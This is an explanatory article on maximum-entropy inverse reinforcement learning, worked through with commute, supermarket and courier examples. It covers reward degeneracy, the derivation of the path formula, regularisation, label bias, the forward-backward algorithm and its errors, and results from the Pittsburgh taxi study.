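# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward weights from demonstrations, and how they hold up when the environment changes

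## Rewards, demonstrations and feature counts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a record of an agent's behaviour to infer the reward the agent is trying to earn. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down a reward (a numerical score for each thing that can happen) and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues developed one IRL method, maximum-entropy IRL, to model how taxi drivers choose their routes (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2008). The method describes behaviour by a short list of measurable features, such as miles of motorway, and infers a reward weight for each, which is the amount one unit of that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward.

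The usual motive for learning a reward from demonstrations is that people can do many tasks whose reward they cannot write down, so showing the task is easier. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not believe they could state the weights. They add that engineers in industry often tweak a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

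### A commute as a Markov decision process

Suppose a commuter drives from Home to Work across a river with a single Bridge. On each side of the river, the commuter chooses between a motorway leg, which has three miles of motorway plus one mile of street to reach it, and a street leg, which has two miles of street.

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the situations the agent can be in, here Home, Bridge and Work. Its actions are the choices available in each state, here "motorway" and "streets". The transition probability T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. On this map every action always leads to its intended state, so T(Bridge | Home, motorway) = 1. If one driver in ten missed the exit and looped back, that probability would be 0.9 and T(Home | Home, motorway) would be 0.1. "Markov"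 means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the driver got there.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A path is one complete run: Home, motorway, Bridge, streets, Work. Policy and transition probabilities together fix how likely each path is:

P(path) = P(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

The reward R(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so the total for a path is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. The commute ends after two steps and needs no discounting, so γ = 1 here. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

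Maximum-entropy IRL in its original form assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Let f(s, a) list the miles of motorway and the miles of street on a leg. Adding these lists up along a path gives its feature counts, f(path), and the reward of the path is then

reward(path) = θ · f(path) = θ₁ × (motorway miles) + θ₂ × (street miles),

where θ holds the reward weights. A driver who dislikes all driving, and street driving four times as much, has θ = (−1, −4).

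| Route | Motorway miles | Street miles | Reward when θ = (−1, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, then motorway | 6 | 2 | −14 |
| Motorway, then streets | 3 | 3 | −15 |
| Streets, then motorway | 3 | 3 | −15 |
| Streets, then streets | 0 | 4 | −16 |

The two mixed routes have identical counts, because a total does not record the order in which the miles came.

Real applications use more features. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 counts per route: miles by road type, by speed and by number of lanes, and the number of times the driver went straight or turned left, right, hard left or hard right. Abbeel and Ng point out that a weighted sum can express any reward if every state and action has its own feature. However, a weight learned for one road then carries no information about any other road.

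### The inverse problem has too many answers

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains a set of demonstrated paths in an MDP whose reward is unknown. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the task is to find the weights θ.

Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on both legs every morning. The weights (−1, −4) are consistent with this choice, since they give that route the highest reward in the table, but so are (−1, −8) and (0, −1). Swapping a street leg for a motorway leg adds three motorway miles and removes one street mile, so every θ with 3θ₁ > θ₂ makes taking the motorway on both legs the best route. The weights θ = (−1, −3) lie on the boundary. They describe a driver who cares only about time and drives at 60 miles an hour on the motorway and 20 on the streets. All four routes take that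 driver twelve minutes, so any choice among them is optimal.

In the extreme case, θ = (0, 0), every path earns zero, so every policy is optimal and the reward is consistent with any demonstration. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy, meaning that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the observation back to Russell in 1998 and note that it holds even for someone with perfect information about the optimal behaviour, so more data does not solve the problem. Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic that prefers the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its rivals.

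How bad the degeneracy is depends on what one assumes about the demonstrator. The all-zero reward works only if the demonstrator is assumed to be strictly optimal and free to break ties in any way. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that constant rewards no longer fit all behaviour in the maximum-entropy framework, which models the demonstrator as a noisy planner who chooses better options more often. If all four routes had the same reward, such a planner would use them equally often, so a constant reward does not fit a commuter who always takes the motorway. Other ambiguities remain under this assumption, including potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that leave the best policy unchanged.

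### What matching the counts guarantees

Abbeel and Ng showed that an imitator can do as well as the demonstrator without ever finding the true weights. Write μ(π) for the expected feature counts of a policy, meaning the average of f(path) over the paths the policy produces, and μ_E for those of the demonstrator. Let θ* be the demonstrator's true weights, which nobody knows. Then:

1. The imitator's expected true reward is E[θ* · f(path)] = θ* · μ(π).
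2. The demonstrator's expected true reward is, in the same way, θ* · μ_E.
3. If μ(π) = μ_E, the two are equal, whatever θ* is.

The argument uses only the fact that the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so it does not require the demonstrator to be good at the task. If the two sets of counts match only to within a distance ε, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest approximation error. The number of demonstrations required by Abbeel and Ng's bound depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states, so having hundreds of thousands of states does not by itself increase it.

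Their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies, and repeats until the margin is small. The guarantee depends only on the feature counts, so it does not cover the weights the algorithm produces along the way.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, two demonstrations with the same collision count produced different collision weights. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit cars. In another, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. Both demonstrations had a collision count of 0.06, on a scale where 1 would mean colliding all the time. For the first style, the algorithm gave collisions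 a weight of +0.108, the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng list for it. For the second, it gave collisions +0.009 and being in the middle lane +0.813. These weights are sensible descriptions of the two drivers, but Abbeel and Ng had no theorem guaranteeing that they would be.

The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the counts were matched. Expected counts depend on the transition probabilities and the layout as well as on the policy, so counts that match on one map may not match on another. For example, a demonstrator might always take the streets and then the motorway, while an imitator tosses a coin each morning to choose between the motorway all the way and the streets all the way. Both average three motorway miles and three street miles, so with θ* = (−1, −4) both earn −15 on average. If roadworks then add two miles to the street leg beyond the Bridge, the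 demonstrator avoids that leg and still earns −15, but the imitator averages four street miles and earns −19. The three-line proof is still valid, but its premise of equal counts no longer holds.

### Why recover a reward when copying would do

Even if matching feature counts is enough for equal performance, the reason to recover the reward weights is that someone can plan with them again when the environment changes.

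Suppose a closure beyond the Bridge now sends motorway traffic on a ten-mile diversion through the streets. A policy copied from the commuter who always takes the motorway still takes it at the Bridge, and earns −40 on that leg under θ = (−1, −4). A planner with the same weights and the new map finds that taking the streets from the Bridge earns −8, so it chooses them, although the commuter never did in the demonstrations.

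Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays the same. Abbeel and Ng describe reinforcement learning as founded on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They tested only its succinctness. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where moves went astray 30% of the time, their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. An imitator that repeated the expert's observed actions, and moved at random in cells where it had seen none, needed far more demonstrations. Both methods were tested in the environment where the expert had acted, so the comparison provides no evidence about transfer.

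Replanning helps only if the recovered reward is close enough to the true one in the respects that matter in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, accept that copying a policy into a changed environment can fail, but point out that rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can also lead to different behaviour there. In the commute example, the weights (−1, −4) and (−1, −8) both fit every trip the commuter made. A bypass then opens from Home to Work that avoids the Bridge, with twelve miles of motorway and one of street. Under (−1, −4) the bypass earns −16 and the old motorway route −14, so the planner keeps the old route. Under (−1, −8) the bypass earns −20 and the old route −22, so the planner switches to the bypass.

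### Many ways to match, and a measure of randomness

Expected counts determine neither the weights nor the behaviour uniquely. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on both legs on 80% of mornings and the streets on both legs on the other 20%. The expected counts are 4.8 motorway miles and 2.4 street miles. No single route has those counts, so an imitator has to mix routes, and Ziebart and colleagues observe that many different mixtures match the counts. The imitator could copy the 80/20 split. It could drive the motorway all the way on 60% of mornings and the motorway then the streets on the other 40%. Or it could choose separately on each leg, taking the motorway with probability 0.8. All three have the same expected counts, so by the matching guarantee they earn the same expected reward on this map.

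Entropy measures how much such mixtures differ in randomness. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits, since its result is easier to guess, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

In the commute example, the 80/20 split between two routes has an entropy of 0.72 bits, the 60/40 split has 0.97, and deciding afresh on each leg, which spreads the trips over all four routes, has 1.44. The two splits have lower entropy because each rules out some routes. A driver with the 80/20 split never takes a mixed route, and one with the 60/40 split never sets out by the streets, but the averages 4.8 and 2.4 give no evidence for either habit. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse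 Reinforcement Learning*, describe the principle of maximum entropy as choosing the most uncertain distribution consistent with the data. Maximum-entropy IRL applies this principle to paths, so here it selects the driver who decides afresh on each leg.

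## How matching feature counts yields reward weights

A driver who chooses independently on each leg of the commute takes the four routes with probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Replacing a motorway leg with a street leg always divides the probability by four. Maximising entropy under matched feature counts produces the same pattern on any map with deterministic transitions, in that a given change in a path's feature counts always multiplies its probability by the same factor. A feature's reward weight is the logarithm of the factor for one additional unit of that feature.

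### From entropy to reward weights

When transitions are deterministic, choosing actions amounts to choosing a path, so the unknown is a probability P(path) for every path from start to goal. Write f̃ for the average feature counts of the demonstrations, which estimate the demonstrator's expected counts μ_E. The 2008 method looks for the probabilities that

maximise H = −Σ P(path) ln P(path)

subject to Σ P(path) f(path) = f̃ and Σ P(path) = 1,

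where each sum runs over all paths. The natural logarithm measures entropy in nats instead of bits (one nat is 1.44 bits), which simplifies the algebra and leaves the answer unchanged.

The standard tool for maximising under constraints is the Lagrange multiplier, a price per unit for violating a constraint. Let θ hold one multiplier per feature, and let ν be the multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Then:

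1. Add the priced constraints to the entropy: Λ = −Σ P ln P + θ · (Σ P f − f̃) + ν(Σ P − 1).
2. Differentiate with respect to the probability of a single path and set the result to zero: −ln P(path) − 1 + θ · f(path) + ν = 0.
3. Solve for the probability: P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) × exp(ν − 1).
4. The last factor is the same for every path, so it can only serve to make the probabilities add up to one. Hence

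P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(path)).

Z is the partition function. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution that matches the counts has as much entropy.

The multipliers θ come from the feature constraints, and the problem includes no reward, but θ · f(path) has the same form as the reward in the previous section. Under the formula, paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so it is natural to read θ as the reward weights of a noisy planner. Gleave and Toyer, who derive the version for random transitions, call this reading "(somewhat) justified" because finding the distribution for a given θ is a planning problem. The multipliers also measure how the constraints affect entropy. If the required average of a feature rises slightly, the highest achievable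 entropy changes by −θ per unit, so a weight of zero means that matching that feature's count does not lower the highest achievable entropy.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula differently. Among the path distributions that match the feature counts, they choose the one closest to a reference distribution built only from the environment's transitions. With deterministic transitions and one starting point, the reference gives all paths equal weight, so this is equivalent to maximizing entropy. Random transitions add a factor to the formula. Either way, the method returns a single set of weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), misleadingly introduces it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, although the distribution in the book's equations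 is over paths.

The derivation also requires Z to be finite, which can fail when paths may be arbitrarily long. Ziebart and colleagues note that it can fail even if every state has a negative reward. Suppose two different loops lead from a junction back to itself, each with a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n loops, and each contributes e^(−0.5n) to Z. Together they contribute about 1.21ⁿ, which increases with n, so Z is infinite. Weights fitted to demonstrations that reach their goal in finitely many steps avoid this problem.

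### Three routes and one feature

Suppose three routes to a supermarket have zero, one and two hard left turns and are otherwise identical. On 20 trips, a driver takes the zero-turn route 14 times, the one-turn route twice and the two-turn route four times. The average is 10/20 = 0.5 hard left turns per trip.

With z = e^θ, the three exponentiated rewards are 1, z and z². Setting the model's average equal to the driver's gives

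(z + 2z²) / (1 + z + z²) = 0.5, which simplifies to 3z² + z − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is z = (√13 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.434, so θ = ln z ≈ −0.83. The table compares the resulting distribution with the driver's record and with another mixture with the same average.

| Distribution | No turns | One turn | Two turns | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's 20 trips | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 1.16 |
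| Half no turns, half one turn | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.616 | 0.268 | 0.116 | 1.30 |

The fitted distribution does not reproduce the driver's record. The driver took the two-turn route twice as often as the one-turn route, but the model gives the one-turn route the higher probability. No value of θ could correct this, because with a single weight the probabilities must rise or fall steadily with the number of turns. If the driver really prefers the two-turn route, perhaps because it passes a petrol station, the model needs another feature to capture that preference.

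### The same weights by maximum likelihood

A statistician might skip entropy altogether, assume the exponential formula, and ask which θ makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of a demonstrated path is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − ln Z(θ).

The demonstrations enter only through their average counts, so any 20 trips with ten hard left turns between them would give the same answer. To find the best θ, differentiate. The derivative of ln Z is (1/Z) Σ f(path) exp(θ · f(path)), which is just the model's expected feature count, so

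∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(path) f(path).

The gradient is the demonstrated counts minus the model's counts. It is zero exactly when the counts match. This was the constraint in the entropy problem, so both problems have the same solution. Their optimal values are also the same except for sign. In the supermarket example, the highest average log-probability is −0.901, and the highest entropy is 0.901 nats.

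L is concave, since ln Z is a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex, and the other term is linear. An algorithm that keeps climbing therefore cannot get stuck on a lower summit. (Ziebart and colleagues and Snoswell and colleagues describe the log-likelihood as convex. They maximise it, so strictly it is the negative that is convex.)

Climbing by hand from θ = 0, with a step equal to the gradient, goes as follows:

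- At θ = 0 all three routes have probability 1/3 and the model averages 1 turn. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so θ moves to −0.5.
- At θ = −0.5, z is 0.607 and Z is 1 + 0.607 + 0.368 = 1.974. The model averages (0.607 + 2 × 0.368)/1.974 = 0.68 turns. The gradient is −0.18, so θ moves to −0.68.

At θ = −0.68 the model averages 0.58 turns, and further steps take θ towards −0.83. A step three times as long would have overshot to −1.5, where the model averages 0.25 turns and the gradient is positive, so the next step would raise θ again. If the model turns left more often than the driver did, the update makes left turns less attractive. On a real map, the hard part is computing the model's expected count, because there are too many paths to list.

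### What the size of a weight means

Dividing one path's probability by another's cancels Z: P(A)/P(B) = exp(θ · (f(A) − f(B))). Each extra hard left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.434. This factor describes how often the driver accepts a turn, which depends on both how much the driver dislikes turning and how consistently the driver acts on that dislike.

The mixture becomes explicit with a temperature τ, a number that measures randomness of choice:

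P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path) / τ).

Only the ratio θ/τ affects behaviour. The 2008 method sets τ = 1, so its estimate is this ratio, whatever the driver's actual temperature. If another driver's trips gave θ = −1.67, with probabilities of 0.82, 0.15 and 0.03, that driver might dislike turns twice as much as the first, or dislike them equally and choose half as erratically. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from the play of competing agents, notes that, in the extreme case, a highly rational agent with little at stake is indistinguishable from a highly irrational one with a great deal at stake.

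In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) try to separate preference from consistency. For example, two shoppers may head for the same electronics shop, one directly and the other with detours into side corridors. The method sorts unlabelled paths into groups, each with one of several weight vectors and one of several temperatures, and fixes the length of every weight vector at one. On 140 yearly tracks of 79 white storks, a criterion that balances fit against the number of parameters favoured four weight vectors and three temperatures over models with a single temperature. However, the data cannot show whether a stork cares more about everything or is more consistent, and the length-one rule treats both cases as greater consistency by convention. Without the rule, a model with more weight vectors and a single temperature could represent greater consistency as longer weight vectors.

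Pooling several demonstrators has a similar effect. If three drivers in four never turn hard left and the fourth always takes the two-turn route, the average is again 0.5 hard left turns and θ is again −0.83, although each driver is consistent. Ziebart and colleagues pooled demonstrations from 25 taxi drivers this way and described the result as the drivers' collective utility function.

Ratios between weights are safer because a common temperature cancels. Ziebart and colleagues reported their taxi weights in seconds, with motorway driving fixed at 65 miles per hour as the reference. On that scale, each additional road segment carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds, whatever its length. In their review of route-choice models, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that even a ratio such as the money value of travel time is valid only if no omitted influence distorts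 either weight.

The overall scale of the weights matters for some uses but not others. Doubling every weight doesn't change the route chosen by a planner that always takes the highest-reward path, but it does change a model's prediction of how often people will use a new road. For such predictions, it also matters what the randomness in the model represents. Tran and colleagues write that it could represent reasons the modeller doesn't observe, people's limited precision in choosing, or just a modelling convenience, and that these interpretations imply different responses to a change. For example, a driver who takes the two-turn route to buy petrol will stop doing so if the petrol station closes, while one who takes it by mistake will not.

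### When the demonstrator never varies

Suppose the driver takes the route without turns on all 20 trips, so that f̃ = 0. The gradient is then the negative of the model's average, and that average is positive for every finite θ because e^θ is never zero. Each step therefore lowers θ, and L keeps rising towards its upper limit without reaching it. In the entropy problem, the only distribution with an average of 0 puts all its probability on the route without turns, but no finite weight gives any other route a probability of exactly zero.

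The same happens with the commuter who takes the motorway on both legs every morning, and in any other case where the demonstrated average lies at the edge of what mixtures of paths can produce. A careful expert will often be at an edge for some feature. The infinite weight is a poor estimate of such an expert's preferences, because a finite weight can easily produce the same demonstrations. For example, a driver with θ = −3 takes the turn-free route with probability 0.95, and would make 20 turn-free trips in a row about 36% of the time.

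Ziebart and colleagues point to a remedy by Dudík and Schapire (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Distribution Estimation with Generalized Regularization*. An average over a few trips is only an estimate, so it makes little sense to demand an exact match. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, work this out in full for a problem in ecology, mapping where a species lives from perhaps a hundred sightings. They let the model's average for feature j differ from the observed one by up to a tolerance βⱼ. Repeating the multiplier argument with this looser constraint turns the likelihood problem into

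maximise L(θ) − Σ βⱼ |θⱼ|.

The penalty subtracts βⱼ from the objective for each unit of a weight's magnitude, so the weight grows in magnitude only while each added unit raises the log-likelihood by more than βⱼ. For the driver who never turns, the gain per unit is the model's average number of turns. This average shrinks as θ falls, and θ stops falling when the average equals β.

| Tolerance β | θ when the driver averages 0.5 turns | θ when the driver averages 0 turns |
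|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.83 | −∞ |
| 0.01 | −0.81 | −4.61 |
| 0.1 | −0.64 | −2.38 |

A small tolerance barely changes the weight of a feature whose average is 0.5, but it largely determines the weight when the average is 0, where the demonstrations supply little more than the sign. Trade-offs involving a feature that averages 0 are therefore unreliable. For example, whether a planner would accept one hard left turn to save ten minutes may depend on the tolerance the modeller chose.

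Dudík and colleagues derive a cautious tolerance from the number of samples. For one feature, 20 trips and 95% confidence, it is about 0.6 turns. A driver who chose at random would average 1 turn, which is within 0.6 of the observed 0.5, so the penalty would set the weight to exactly zero. In their experiments, they used a tolerance proportional to the feature's standard deviation in the sample divided by the square root of the sample size. With a constant of one, that gives about 0.18 turns here. Applied literally, this rule fails for the driver who never turns, because a feature that never varies has a standard deviation of zero and so gets no tolerance. Their theory suggests using a value slightly larger than the sample variance, and the extra term would keep the tolerance above zero in this case.

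A squared penalty, αθ²/2, also keeps the weights finite. With α = 0.1, it gives a weight of about −1.8 for the driver who never turns. In Bayesian terms, either penalty corresponds to a prior belief that weights are probably small. For the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which has an effect similar to that of the absolute-value penalty.

### Noise in whole paths or in single actions

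Other inverse reinforcement learning methods place the noise in individual actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An action-level model assumes that

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q*(s, a)).

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good roads from A to B. Road 3 leaves A on its own, while roads 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then fork. The action-level model gives each of the two choices at A a probability of 50%, because they are equally good, and then splits the shared stretch's 50% evenly at the fork. Road 3 therefore gets 50%, and roads 1 and 2 get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each road a probability of one third.

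The maximum-entropy model can also be written as a rule for single actions, with a different measure of value. Replace the value of the best continuation by a soft value that adds up all continuations:

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + V(next state).

A soft-optimal policy picks each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Tran and colleagues show that the intermediate values cancel along a path, leaving exp(reward of the path − V(start)). This is the path formula with Z = exp(V(start)). If each road in the example has reward r, then heading for the fork has a soft value of r + ln 2, because two roads lie beyond it. It therefore gets twice the probability of road 3.

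The action-level model has a defect known as label bias. It divides probability separately at each junction, so a path through many junctions loses probability at every one. If road 3's reward is 0.2 lower than that of the other two roads, the action-level model still gives it 45%, against 27.5% for each of the others, so the worst road is the most likely. The maximum-entropy model gives road 3 a probability of 29% and the others 35.5% each.

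On the taxi data, the maximum-entropy model did somewhat better than the action-level model. Its most likely route overlapped at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of withheld trips, compared with 50.4% for the action-level model. It also assigned the drivers' routes about 2.9 times the probability, on a geometric average.

People may not split equally among three routes, though. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked participants to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw two additional routes on the right, similar to the existing one and just as short. The exponential path formula counts each route separately and predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, but 41% went left. Bobu and colleagues propose dividing a path's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many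 similar paths exist, which predicts no change from 47.5%. With only 37 people in the second group, the result is evidence against 23% but is consistent with a wide range of other values. Transport researchers have long known about this problem, and Tran and colleagues describe several corrections for routes that share roads.

Near-duplicate routes affect the recovered weights as well as the predictions. Suppose the map to the supermarket had three two-turn routes instead of one, and the driver still averaged 0.5 turns. The equation becomes 9z² + z − 1 = 0, and θ is −1.26 instead of −0.83. The formula counts each two-turn route as a separate option, so θ must be more negative to keep the average at 0.5. If the driver regards the three routes as a single option, the driver's dislike of turning has not changed, and the method overstates it by about half.

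## Computing the expected counts, from taxi routes to neural networks

Each step towards the right θ requires the model's expected feature counts, an average over every path. On a street grid of 20 by 20 blocks, about 138 billion shortest routes join opposite corners, and detours add many more. But the grid has only 441 junctions, and all routes through a junction have the same options from there on. The algorithm Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 therefore does a small calculation for each junction instead of one for each route.

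### Two passes over a small map

Suppose a courier rides from a depot A to a customer G through one-way streets, each one block long. Streets lead from A to B and C, from B to C and G, and from C to G. The only feature is the number of blocks, and its current weight is θ = −0.69, so each block halves a route's exponentiated reward. The routes A–B–G and A–C–G have exponentiated rewards of 1/4 each, and A–B–C–G has 1/8. Their sum is Z = 0.625, their probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%, and the average length is 2.2 blocks. The algorithm reaches the same average without listing routes:

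1. **Backward pass.** Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from s to the goal. Set Z(G) = 1 and work backwards with Z(s) = Σ exp(θ · f(s, a)) Z(s′), where the sum runs over the actions in s and s′ is the state each one leads to. This gives Z(C) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, then Z(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, then Z(A) = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.
2. **Action probabilities.** Divide each term of the sum by its total. At A, the courier heads for B with probability 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 and for C with probability 0.4. At B, the probabilities are 2/3 for G and 1/3 for C.
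3. **Forward pass.** Put all the probability on A and move it through the streets with these action probabilities. After one step, 0.6 is at B and 0.4 at C. After two steps, 0.2 is at C and 0.8 at G. After three, everything is at G.
4. **Visit frequencies.** Add up the probability at each state over time. The courier visits A once, B 0.6 times and C 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 times on average. Each departure adds one block, so the expected count is 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2.

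Z(s) is the exponential of the soft value V(s), so the second step gives the soft-optimal policy. If the real courier averages 2.1 blocks, the gradient is −0.1, and the updates converge to θ ≈ −1.50.

If the street between B and C becomes two-way, the courier could circle between them any number of times, so one backward sweep no longer covers every route and the sweep must be repeated. If the goal starts at 1 and every other state at 0, repeated sweeps at θ = −0.69 give Z(B) = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching 1. The 2008 algorithm instead starts every state at 1, which at first counts unfinished routes as if they had reached the goal. The companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, starts only the goal at 1, as in this example. Both versions reach the same values after enough sweeps.

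Each sweep on this map shrinks the remaining error by a factor of exp(θ), so at θ = 0 the sums never converge. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) prove the general condition, which concerns the matrix of exponentiated rewards between non-goal states. The training loss is finite if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which the total for unfinished paths eventually changes with each extra step. When the rewards came close to zero during their training runs, the loss spiked, so they had to choose starting values and learning rates carefully.

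### Where the published algorithm miscounts

The two passes give exact counts for the courier because each turn always leads where it should. Snoswell and colleagues showed that the algorithm can return wrong counts when actions have random outcomes. In that case, the path formula multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its transitions, which makes lucky outcomes more likely in the model than in the environment. The forward pass doesn't account for this shift because it uses the environment's transition probabilities.

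Suppose a single action leads with equal chance to a clear road with reward 0 or a flooded road with reward −1.10 (e^−1.10 ≈ 1/3). The forward pass gives the flooded road an expected count of 0.5. The path formula gives the clear road a weight of 0.5 × 1 and the flooded road a weight of 0.5 × 1/3, so the flooded road's correct count, after normalizing, is 0.25. Snoswell and colleagues base their proof on an extreme case where the start and every transition are uniformly random, so the published algorithm computes uniform visits whatever the rewards are. Their proof also covers a 2010 revision of the algorithm, and Ziebart confirmed to them that the published methods are approximate.

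Their replacement computes two sums. Let α(s, t) be the total, over all partial paths that reach s at step t, of transition probability times exponentiated reward. Let β(s′, t+1) be the corresponding total over all ways to continue from s′. Then

P(s, a, s′ at step t) = α(s, t) × T(s′|s, a) exp(reward of the step) × β(s′, t+1) / Z.

Because β appears in the formula, rewards that lie ahead now affect the probability of outcomes as well as of actions. For the flooded road, the formula gives (0.5 × 1/3)/(2/3) = 0.25. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* had already combined sums from both ends in this way, but only for roads where every turn succeeds. (A model that treats luck partly as a choice is itself questionable, and the causal-entropy version of the method avoids it.)

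The replacement also handles demonstrations of different lengths. Computing separate continuations for every possible length makes the amount of computation grow with the square of the longest length. Snoswell and colleagues avoid this by adding a dummy state with no reward and padding shorter paths with it until all have the same length. The amount of computation then grows linearly. Padding made their program about 10 times faster on a 16-cell grid and about 100 times faster on a 64-cell grid.

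Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on the 16-cell grid, where the agent slips on ice. They planned with each learned reward and added up the true value that the resulting policy lost over all starting cells. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for the 2010 one. The difference is large, but it comes from one tiny environment with very unreliable moves. The exact algorithm's loss did not vanish with more data, because even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. It fell to zero when they kept only the successful episodes, perhaps because a model that favours lucky outcomes suits lucky demonstrations.

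A second test, on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto with 292,604 road segments, is harder to interpret. The 2008 algorithm predicted routes far worse than the exact one, and worse than choosing the shortest route. Random transitions cannot be the cause, because turns in the Porto model always succeed. The model's random starting points may be, because the forward pass mishandles them in the same way as random transitions, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

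### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The original study gave much better results. Ziebart and colleagues tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, recording over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the GPS positions to a network of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them, then split the data into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained the model on 20% of the rest and tested it on 7,403 trips.

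To save time and limit loops, training on the 22 feature counts compared each driver's route with a fixed set of reasonably good routes rather than with every possible path. For each test trip, the models predicted a route given the origin and destination.

| Model | Average share of route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest-time routing | 72.38% | 43.12% |
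| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-level model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-level model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum-margin planning finds weights that make the demonstrated route score better than every other route by a margin. It works poorly when no single reward makes the demonstrations optimal, as with 25 imperfect drivers. MaxEnt IRL's advantage over the other models was statistically significant, but it led the best action-level result by only about one percentage point of distance. Most of its 6.4-point gain over fastest-time routing therefore came from learning reward weights for roads and turns, which the action-level model also does.

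One set of weights applied to every trip, although the trips had different destinations. In the MDP, changing the destination changes only the road segment where the trip ends and costs stop accumulating. The roads, transition probabilities and feature definitions stay the same, so a cost per mile or per left turn learned on trips to the airport also applies to trips to the stadium.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* shows how much this sharing helps. Ziebart and colleagues compared the maximum-entropy model with one that predicts each turn from what drivers had done at the same junction on the way to the same destination. That second model predicted 85.8% of turns correctly when it treated the whole city as one destination, but only 59.3% when it divided the map into four million destinations, because few earlier trips matched. The maximum-entropy model used the exact destination and predicted 91.0%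 of turns correctly, or 93.2% with added features for traffic and time of day.

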